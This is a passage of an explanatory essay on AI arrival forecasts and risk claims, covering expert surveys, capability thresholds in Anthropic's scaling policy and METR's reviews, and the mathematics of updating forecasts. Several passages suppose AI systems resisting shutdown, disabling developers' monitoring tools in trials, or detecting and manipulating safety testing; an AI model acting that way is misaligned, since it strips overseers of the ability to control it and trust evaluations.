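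The rapid world has powerful AI for longer, so a fivefold higher risk there doesn't mean that faster progress makes AI five times as dangerous. Suppose powerful AI carried the same small risk every year, no matter how quickly people had developed it. People would live with that risk for 70 years before 2100 if the AI arrived in 2030, but for only 30 years if it arrived in 2070. The total risk by 2100 would be more than twice as high with the early arrival.

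Some of the slow worlds might also never get such AI this century. In the panel's previous wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they ever did. Those figures cover all the scenarios, so the chance should be lower if progress is slow until 2030. If it were 50%, and all the danger came at the moment of arrival, the difference in the chance of arrival would make the rapid world about twice as risky as the slow one. The rest of the fivefold gap would need another explanation.

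The explanation could be the speed of progress or the power of the AI. In the rapid scenario, AI is much stronger in 2030 and might stay stronger for decades. The panelists also expected greater benefits from it. The possible gains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* include a ten-year jump in life expectancy. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) combines even more factors in its "Take-Off" scenario, where fast progress comes with misaligned systems and companies that neglect safety to win a race. A reader frightened by that scenario cannot tell how much of the fear is due to speed.

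The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its questions "partially" identify the extra risk from rapid progress. A clearer test would keep the AI the same and vary only its arrival date. Panelists could suppose that AI matching the best humans arrives in 2030, estimate the chance of catastrophe within the next ten years, and then do the same for 2050. If the two estimates differed, longer exposure to the AI could not explain the difference.

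### Dates that moved while the danger estimate stayed put

Grace and her colleagues come closer to that test in their surveys, because they told respondents to assume, for the main question about the danger, that the AI would exist at some point. This AI was "high-level machine intelligence", which could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the 738 respondents together gave it a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT, 2,778 respondents together put the 50% date at 2047, 13 years earlier.

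The median estimate of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both years, as it had been in a similar survey in 2016. The mean fell from 14% to 9%. If researchers had thought, as McAleese did, that each lost year of preparation added a percentage point to the danger, their estimates should have risen by about 13 points.

One explanation is that the dates moved for reasons that had little to do with self-accelerating progress. The median answer about an intelligence explosion was an "even chance" in both years. The survey results therefore fit the worked example, in which a date that moves without changing P(S) leaves the danger unchanged. But they would also fit if researchers thought that a shorter timeline made AI more dangerous and that the new chatbots were reassuringly easy to control, with the two effects canceling out.

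The answers may also have been too rough to reveal a connection. Five percent is a convenient round number for "unlikely but possible", and the dates depended heavily on wording. In 2023, people asked for the year by which the AI had a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The change from 2022 to 2023 is still real, because Grace and her colleagues used the same mix of wordings each time, but treating either date as a firm belief would be a mistake.

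Critics have objected more to the questions about danger. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Leading questions could make the 5% too high, but they would not easily explain why it stayed at 5% when the dates moved, since the wording hardly changed. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

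These surveys are now several years old. Grace ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 she wrote that its results were still "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the extinction question, and it still compares them with the human answers from 2023. None of the published surveys can therefore show whether the danger estimate has stayed steady through the much faster progress since then.

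Researchers' opinions about the pace of AI may have changed since 2023. That year, 35% of the researchers surveyed said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The questions were different, so the figures do not measure a change precisely. Researchers could also want to slow down without thinking the danger is greater, because the same danger is more urgent if they expect advanced AI sooner.

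## Stating risk claims by capability level instead of calendar date

Because the date and the danger need separate estimates, some people prefer to leave the date out of the warning. They say that AI will be dangerous once it can do some particular thing, rather than by 2027. Such a claim uses a capability threshold, which is a stated, measurable level of ability at which a risk claim or a duty to take precautions begins to apply.

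A warning tied to a capability level does not become a false alarm merely because a year has ended. It also remains useful if AI arrives early. Someone who had heard "dangerous by 2040" might plan to worry only in the late 2030s, even if AI could do X well before then, but the warning "dangerous once it can do X" would prompt them to start as soon as it could.

Capability thresholds also make forecasters easier to compare. Two people can give the same chance of catastrophe by 2035 and still disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given capability level. If both estimated the risk at the same threshold, their answers would reveal that disagreement.

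### Translating a dated claim

A reader of the *AI 2027* scenario might tell a friend that "AI will be out of control by the end of 2027". The first step in restating this claim by capability level is to name the ability that is supposed to cause the trouble. In the scenario that ability is AI research, but "AI can do AI research" is too vague, since AI already writes code and runs experiments. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains a stricter version: models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

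The next step is to find a test of whether AI can replace a whole research staff, but no existing test measures this directly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the research abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tasks of its own, including an open-ended research project and a low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Such tasks test whether AI is good at parts of the job, but a research staff must also choose which ideas deserve months of computing time and notice when an exciting result is wrong.

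A closer test would have AI run one research program for six months and a human team run a similar one. Outside experts would then judge the results without knowing which was which. This would be expensive, but it would measure something close to the ability the claim is about.

"Out of control" must then be defined as an event people could recognize. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. One observable form of this would be a developer trying to shut down an AI system and failing for at least a month. The claim also needs a probability and a time limit that starts when AI passes the research test. The translated version might read: "Once AI passes the research test, there is a 20% chance that within two years some developer will try to shut down an AI system and fail for at least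 a month."

Two quiet years after the test would be weak evidence against the claim. Suppose a rival claim puts the chance at 1%. Two quiet years have a probability of 80% under the original claim and 99% under the rival, a likelihood ratio of about 0.81. An observer who initially thought the two claims equally likely would lower the probability of the original only from 50% to about 45%.

A more useful translation would also include predictions that people can check before any disaster, such as that AI systems close to the threshold will sometimes disable their developers' monitoring tools in controlled trials. If outside researchers ran many such trials and never saw this happen, the 20% estimate should fall before any AI passes the research test. It should not fall to zero, because AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, as Anthropic acknowledges in its policy.

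The translated claim is much clearer than the original, but it no longer tells the friend whether to worry this decade.

### From if-then commitments to company policies

Reaching a capability threshold can also trigger obligations. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have safeguards Y in place if its AI model has capability X. The publication Transformer credits the idea jointly to METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, among others.

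The commitments had partly political appeal. Karnofsky pointed out that companies and governments could adopt them without agreeing on whether major AI risks were imminent, which he called "a polarized topic". They only had to agree on what a given situation would require. Someone who expects a capability in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2070 can sign the same commitment, and the second person will consider it a small burden.

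By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks tying commitments to AI capabilities, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by a summit in France in early 2025. That month, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) described six future capabilities that might warrant commitments in advance.

Anthropic has since kept the capability thresholds in its policy but weakened its commitment to the safeguards tied to them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. It lists capability thresholds alongside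 two sets of safeguards: those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the more ambitious set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or will "imminently" develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so "soon". The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon develop one, can make a strong argument for its safety, while Anthropic's own precautions lag behind theirs. Both promises depend on when rivals will reach a level of capability, so a company cannot keep them without forecasting dates.

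### Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met either by replacing the research staff or by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic counts the acceleration as having occurred if it can "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest extended pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and at twice the pace it would otherwise expect. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

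Doubling the pace here means making two years of normal progress in one year. Anthropic's example uses effective scale-up, which combines extra computing power with better algorithms. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3, or 9 times. At double the pace, it would be about 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR, which had access to a private version, accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports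 that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

Nobody can measure the pace of AI precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's later estimate of roughly a doubling had a range of about 1.3 to 3.

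Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. In early November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A week later, it announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 10, that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, who quotes the passage, the determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what Anthropic had observed from current models. The day before that filing, in the safety documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

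It makes sense to let expectations meet a threshold because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research that caused it is finished. A company that waits for the scores will take precautions late. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Flood forecasters face a similar problem, and they issue warnings when heavy rain falls upstream instead of waiting for the river to reach the town.

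But flood forecasters also say how high the river will rise and when. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or by what date. It also did not say how sure it was, and "expect" could mean anything from a little over 50% to near certainty. If the new models disappoint and the pace in late 2027 is well below double, Anthropic might concede that it was wrong, or it might answer that it still expects the doubling later. The declaration gives outsiders no way to hold it to either answer. In this respect, the declaration is harder to test than "dangerous by 2027", which has a deadline.

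The company's current rate of progress is easier to check, but only for people with access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Zinner, the material METR could not share included forecasts for future models.

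It is also unclear what the declaration requires Anthropic to do. Under the policy, a heavily redacted risk report must go to an outside reviewer if it covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold based on what it expects, but its newest model has not crossed it, the rule may not yet apply. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Even before the declaration, and within days of METR reporting the acceleration, others had turned this finding about capability back into timeline claims. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz wrote that full self-improvement might be less than a year away, and he also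 called the extrapolation naive.

An alternative to forecasting is to set the trigger well below the level of ability that seems dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective scale-up between the point where its tests raised an alarm and the point of real concern. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Even with a perfectly chosen buffer, the time people have depends on the pace of progress. A sixfold buffer lasts about ten months at the 9-fold annual rate in Anthropic's example, and about five months at the 81-fold rate.

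### Thresholds that move and tests that wear out

A claim with no date can go untested indefinitely. If somebody says that AI will be dangerous once it can replace a company's research staff, and AI still can't do that in 2080, the claim has not failed. It hasn't gained any support either, but its author can repeat it every year without being proved wrong. Barnett and his colleagues' complaint about unfalsifiable theories applies to any claim whose threshold is so far off that existing AI provides no evidence for or against it.

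The author can also change the threshold. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for AI that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level first considered, did not call for those safeguards, so it made the ability a checkpoint that would prompt further tests. The same revision added a threshold for AI research. The company split that threshold into two levels in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and adjusted the research threshold again in April and July.

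The July revision clarified that the threshold would remain unmet if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace was steady or slowing because of other obstacles. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which "has proven difficult to operationalize". That reason is coherent, but the company settled the question only five weeks before publishing a report that found the threshold unmet, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much the new wording mattered.

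In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold. The November declaration is some evidence against the most cynical form of this view, since Anthropic could have changed the wording again but instead announced that it had met the threshold. However, Anthropic gave up little by announcing this, because meeting the threshold does not by itself require it to pause.

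Tests can also become saturated, which means that AI systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish a strong system from a stronger one. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August 2026. The title of METR's update three months later ends with the warning that these abilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Tests tend to saturate just as AI gets close to the threshold, when people most need to know how capable it is.

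Without a good test, companies turn to softer evidence, which is easier to dispute. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared later, and it would probably have disagreed on the original evidence alone. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that similar surveys had not produced well-calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. This second objection was good because Anthropic's declaration in November rested on acceleration, not full automation.

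Finally, planners cannot tell from a threshold alone when to begin. Anthropic's planned measures for its research threshold include ambitious security projects, which it calls "moonshots", and a system that beats paid outsiders at finding ways around its safeguards. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of the moonshots from May 15 to September 30 to concentrate on other security work. It completed the system on October 6, nearly three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A safeguard is ready in time only if the company finishes it before AI reaches the threshold, so planners have to estimate both dates.

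### Putting the dates back

The obvious remedy is to publish the threshold together with probabilities over dates. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster adds these estimates to the translated claim:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI passes the research test by the end of 2027 | 25% |
| AI passes it by the end of 2030 | 55% |
| AI passes it by the end of 2040 | 85% |
| A developer fails to shut down an AI system, within two years of AI passing the test | 20% |

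The first three rows are a timeline claim and the last is a danger claim, and people can grade them separately. If no AI has passed the test by the end of 2027, the forecaster has no reason to be embarrassed, because she gave that outcome a 75% chance. If none has passed by the end of 2040, she has made a serious mistake about timing, and saying that the danger was always conditional doesn't excuse it.

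The table also helps planners. If the forecaster is right, a government that needs four years to build an inspection agency and starts at the end of 2026 has a 55% chance of being too late. If it instead waited until AI passed the test, it would have no agency for the next four years, when it most needed one.

Anthropic could have made its declaration testable in the same way, for instance by giving a 70% chance that its rate of progress on a named index would be double the old rate by the end of June 2027. Publishing that forecast would probably help competitors much less than publishing the evidence behind it.

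Pairing works only if the threshold stays fixed. If the forecaster later decides that another ability matters more, she should publish a second table and keep grading the first. Someone else should decide whether AI has passed the test, and the forecaster should say in advance what will replace the test if it saturates. One substitute is a vote, as in the LEAP panel's question about whether most panelists would agree that AGI existed. A vote cannot saturate as a benchmark can, although the panelists' idea of AGI may change over the years.

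Readers may also ignore most of the table. A newspaper could take the 55% and report that an expert predicts uncontrollable AI by 2030, although by her figures the chance that AI passes the test by then and the shutdown failure follows is only 11% (0.55 × 0.20). She can't prevent that headline, but if no such failure has happened by the end of 2030, anyone who looks up the original forecast will find that she gave a 45% chance that AI wouldn't have passed the test by then.

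## How much a forecast should change when the predicted date passes

The forecaster in the last example gave AI a 25% chance of passing the research test by the end of 2027, 55% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2040. If 2027 ends without a pass, 75 of her 100 percentage points remain. The chance she gives a pass by the end of 2030 becomes 30/75, or 40%, and the chance by the end of 2040 becomes 60/75, or 80%. If she had spread her probability evenly within each period, her median moves from the middle of 2030 to the middle of 2033.

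One year without the predicted event has moved her date by three years, although she has learned nothing else. The new figures follow from her original forecast, so she could have published both sets together. A listener deciding whether to believe that forecast at all needs a different calculation.

### How a miss changes trust in a forecaster

Suppose forecaster A gave a 40% chance that some kind of AI would arrive by a certain date, and forecaster B gave 5%. A listener initially thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right. The date passes without the AI. That outcome had a probability of 0.60 if A was right and 0.95 if B was right, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The probability the listener gives to A's figure being right should fall from 50% to about 39%.

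If the AI had arrived, the ratio would have been 0.40/0.05, or 8, and trust in A would have risen to 89%, a much larger change than the drop caused by the miss.

Forecaster C, unlike A, gave 95%. If C was right, the miss had a probability of only 5%, so trust in C should fall from 50% to 5%. Amodei's forecast of "almost certainly" by 2030 is much closer to C's than to A's.

A single quiet year is usually weaker evidence than either of these cases. If one forecaster gave 5% for the year and another gave 1%, the ratio is 0.95/0.99, so someone who trusted them equally should lower their trust in the first only from 50% to 49%. People may well read too much into evidence this weak. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that market prices move too much when signals are weak and too little when they are strong, which matched the results of their experiment. If readers of AI forecasts behave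 the same way, they will make too much of one quiet year and too little of C's failure.

### Waiting for a bus that may not come

A long wait affects two probabilities that people find hard to tell apart. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running. If it is, one bus will come before midnight, with an equal chance of arriving in each of the six five-minute intervals.

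One easy way to solve the problem is to picture ten equally likely slots, six for the five-minute intervals and four for "no bus tonight". Each interval that passes without a bus removes one slot. The chance that a bus will come at all falls from 6/10 to 5/9 at 11:35, 3/7 at 11:45 and 1/5 at 11:55. Meanwhile, the chance that it will come in the next five minutes rises from 1/10 to 1/9, 1/7 and 1/5. The tourist should gradually lose hope of a bus while watching the road more closely.

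Sixty-one students tried this problem or a similar one about a lost letter. None worked out the right numbers, and only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises. In about two thirds of the answers, the student kept one of the chances fixed.

The post *Hope Function* applies the same mathematics to someone who checks every year whether anyone has created AI. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that it will arrive within 30 years, spread evenly, and a 40% chance that it never will. After 15 years without AI, her probability that it will arrive by the end of the 30 years has fallen to 43%, but her probability that it will arrive in the next five years has risen from 10% to 14%. She has more reason to prepare for AI arriving soon, although she is more doubtful that it will ever arrive.

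### Why an honest date can keep moving

An event's hazard rate is the chance that it happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. In the bus problem, the hazard rate rises as the night goes on. The simplest alternative is a constant hazard rate.

Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which reaches one half after about 13.5 years. At the end of 2026, the median arrival date is therefore the middle of 2040. If the AI doesn't arrive in 2027, the chance for 2028 is still 5% and the median wait is still 13.5 years, so the median date becomes the middle of 2041. An honest forecaster's date becomes a year later with each year that passes without the AI. Sticking to 2040 would be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to think that a radioactive atom is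 closer to decaying because it has lasted a long time.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models AI agents on long tasks as having a constant chance of failing each minute. Under this model, the time an agent can work with an 80% chance of success is about a third of the time it can work with a 50% chance. Similarly, if a forecaster assumes a constant chance of arrival each year, a median wait of 13.5 years implies a 20% chance of arrival within about four and a half years, so an arrival that early would not show that she was badly wrong.

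If she instead spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2026 to the start of 2046, her median is 2036. If the AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, her probability is spread over the remaining 15 years, and her median moves to 2038.5. The median moves back only half a year for each year that passes without the AI, so her median wait shrinks from 10 years to 7.5. The annual hazard rate rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 because the same total probability is spread over fewer years.

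A rising hazard rate makes sense when an event needs several steps. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* gives the example of India's nuclear arsenal growing from 160 warheads to 200. India must first build the 161st, then the 162nd, so the chance of reaching 200 in a given month is tiny at first and grows later. If AGI also needs a series of advances, seeing several of them in a year could reasonably bring the expected date closer, even if AGI hasn't arrived.

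### When nobody knows the hazard rate

AI's hazard rate is unknown, so forecasters have to estimate it, partly from the years that have passed without the predicted event. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the same problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of *N* days. He assumed that the daily chance was fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. His answer, the rule of succession, was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

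*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI, which it defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The report counted from 1956, when AI research began as a field, which gave 64 years without AGI by 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036.

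Davidson rejected that answer, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious projects rarely succeed so fast. His solution was to start with more imaginary failures. If there are β of them and one imaginary success, then:

chance on the first trial = 1/(1 + β)

chance on the next trial after *m* real failures = 1/(1 + β + *m*)

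Laplace's rule is the case where β is 1. Davidson illustrates how the starting probability affects the update with a traveler who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she began by giving rain a 1/2 chance each day, she should now give it 1/12. If she began at 1/50, she should only go down to 1/60. The first estimate falls much further because ten dry days would surprise someone who expected rain every other day far more than someone who expected a desert.

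For AGI, Davidson favored a first-year chance of about 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He based this on comparisons such as how long other ambitious fields of science and engineering took to reach their goals, and how often mathematicians settle notable conjectures (about 1 in 170 each year). Sixty-four years without AGI lower the annual chance from 1/300 to only 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

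Under this rule, the median wait after *m* failures is β + *m* years. Every quiet year makes the wait a year longer and so moves the median date two years later. AI has not become harder to build in the meantime, but the forecaster has learned that it was probably harder all along. The three kinds of forecast therefore respond differently to a quiet year:

| Forecast | Hazard rate | Median wait | Median date |
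|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over a fixed period | Rises | Half a year shorter | Half a year later |
| Known, constant hazard rate | Stays the same | Unchanged | One year later |
| Unknown hazard rate, as in Laplace's rule | Estimate falls | One year longer | Two years later |

Besides counting each calendar year as a trial, Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. By the computing power measure, a year in which computing power doubles contains about 70 trials, because it takes about 70 increases of 1% to double. A year without AGI is therefore much stronger evidence that AGI is difficult when computing power is growing fast than when it is growing slowly. But if the fast growth continues, many more trials will follow soon. Davidson's central estimates of the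 probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' time and 15% with computing power.

He then combined several versions of the model, giving less weight to any version that had made AGI likely by 2020. He estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, though other reasonable choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who put the chance below about 5% would need to have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

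A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, objected that research on AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. The objection is a serious problem for the 8% figure, since the first-trial chance affects the result more than any other input, and Davidson called his arguments for that chance fairly weak. It is less of a problem for his point about long records of failure, which holds for any low starting chance.

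The model also leaves out how close AI has come to AGI. Six more years without AGI would lower the annual chance only from 1/364 to 1/370, whatever else happened in those years. Most forecasters did take AI's progress into account. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates. In one of those surveys, Grace's, the 50% date moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year. With a constant hazard rate, a year without AGI would by itself have moved the date to 2061, so the year's news must have brought it forward by 14 years.

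### What a forecaster can expect in advance

If a forecaster knows that she will be less confident next year, it seems that she should be less confident now. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the precise form of this idea. For any claim H and any possible observation E:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A forecaster's present probability must equal the average of her possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of this rule with the witch trials described in 1631 by a priest who had heard the confessions of the accused. In those trials, both fear and calm counted as proof of guilt. Similarly, nobody can consistently treat both fast and slow progress as evidence that AI will arrive by 2040.

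The forecaster who gives the AI a 5% chance of arriving each year puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2040 at 51.2% at the end of 2026. If the AI doesn't arrive in 2027, which has a 95% chance, she will lower her forecast to 48.7%. If it does arrive, which has a 5% chance, she will raise it to 100%. The average of these forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.95 × 48.7% + 0.05 × 100%, or 51.2%. Her expected revision is therefore zero, even though she can be 95% sure that she will lower her forecast slightly.

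Yudkowsky has elsewhere mocked people who slowly update in predictable directions. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that only the average expected change has to be zero, so a forecaster can rationally expect many small steps one way and a rare jump the other way. This is normal for questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, but it can also happen without one. Someone who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election should expect most of the news to favor that candidate. She might be twice as likely to move up to 63% as down to 54%, and her expected change would still be zero because the drop is twice as large as the rise.

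Average arrival dates follow the same rule as probabilities. If the AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 20 years. A year without an arrival moves the average date one year later, while an arrival during the year fixes the date 19 years earlier than the forecaster had expected. The two balance, since 0.95 × 1 equals 0.05 × 19. But until the AI arrives, the public sees only the delays and not the jump that would balance them. An honest forecaster who gave the same chance every year would therefore publish later and later medians until the AI arrived.

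### Revisions that would show bias

That defense has limits, which depend heavily on the length of the predicted wait. Suppose two people have each moved their median date back by a year every year for 15 years. One has always said that the AI was 13.5 years away, and the other has always said three. If the first was right about the hazard rate, the chance of 15 quiet years was 46%. If the second was right, it was about 3%, or one half to the fifth power. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the first about 15 times as much as the second. The second person should also have changed their forecast during the wait. Under the rule that moves a date two years for every quiet year, their median wait should have grown from three years to 18.

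Readers can also check a revised forecast against the forecaster's original probabilities. If she spread her probability evenly from 2026 to 2046, and five years pass without the event or any other relevant evidence, her new median should be 2038.5. If she announces 2041, she has either changed her mind for some other reason, which she should explain, or never believed the even spread. One such discrepancy is not enough to tell whether she is honestly correcting her forecast or avoiding an awkward result.

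Large swings can also be a sign of bias. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure how much a person changes her mind by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. They measure her uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero when she is certain. For a rational person, the total movement must on average equal the drop in uncertainty. Someone who starts at 50% and learns the answer should therefore have a total movement of 0.25 on average. A forecaster who goes back and forth between 50% and 20% adds 0.09 with each change and passes that average on the third.

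Augenblick and Rabin applied the measure to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than there should have been. But they needed many forecasts to show this. By their simplest bound, a single record that starts at 50% becomes suspicious only when its total movement exceeds 5, which would take 56 of those swings. A slow slide adds almost nothing to the total, so a single record of small steps can never look suspicious by this test.

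Dates without probabilities are even less informative. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of average values, however wildly it jumps, could come from a rational person facing the right kind of uncertainty. A list of someone's average predicted arrival years therefore cannot prove bias unless she also said how widely her probability was spread. That spread may grow over time. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty in its forecast, one of the forecasters answered that on average it should, but that the uncertainty could increase if AI came to look further away, because more of the probability would fall in the long tail of late dates.

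The most direct test is calibration. As Lewis explains, events that a forecaster calls 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. If her first forecasts pass this test but her later ones are too cautious, she is probably reacting too slowly to news. Checking both sets of forecasts requires many questions with known answers, including those where the event happened early. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no such record. The general move toward earlier dates could mean that forecasters had been too slow to notice progress, or that they responded correctly to surprising news. Only predictions about smaller steps in AI have come due often enough to help decide between these explanations.

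## Which AI arrival predictions came true and which failed

The best-known failed predictions date from the first two decades of AI research, when several of its founders expected machines to match people within a generation. In the 2020s, forecasters have more often underestimated progress.

### The founders' optimism

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music of considerable aesthetic value. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after his deadline. Simon also said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no specific date. In 1960 he set a deadline, writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

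Another founder, Marvin Minsky, was more cautious at first. In 1961, when he was 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." This had not happened when he died in 2016, although the statement is not strictly false because he said "may". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is at most 30 years, that forecast had failed by the end of 1997.

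Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early predictions for Open Philanthropy. He found that some pioneers had been far too optimistic, but that people often exaggerate how much hype there was. For example, he doubts that Simon's 1960 sentence described human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage determines which jobs are best left to people, and Simon still thought that machines would be technologically able to do all of them by 1980.

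Minsky may never have made the most famous AI prediction, that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying so in *Life* magazine in 1970, but Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and suggested that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor might explore the Moon for months. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* still attributes part of the quotation to Minsky.

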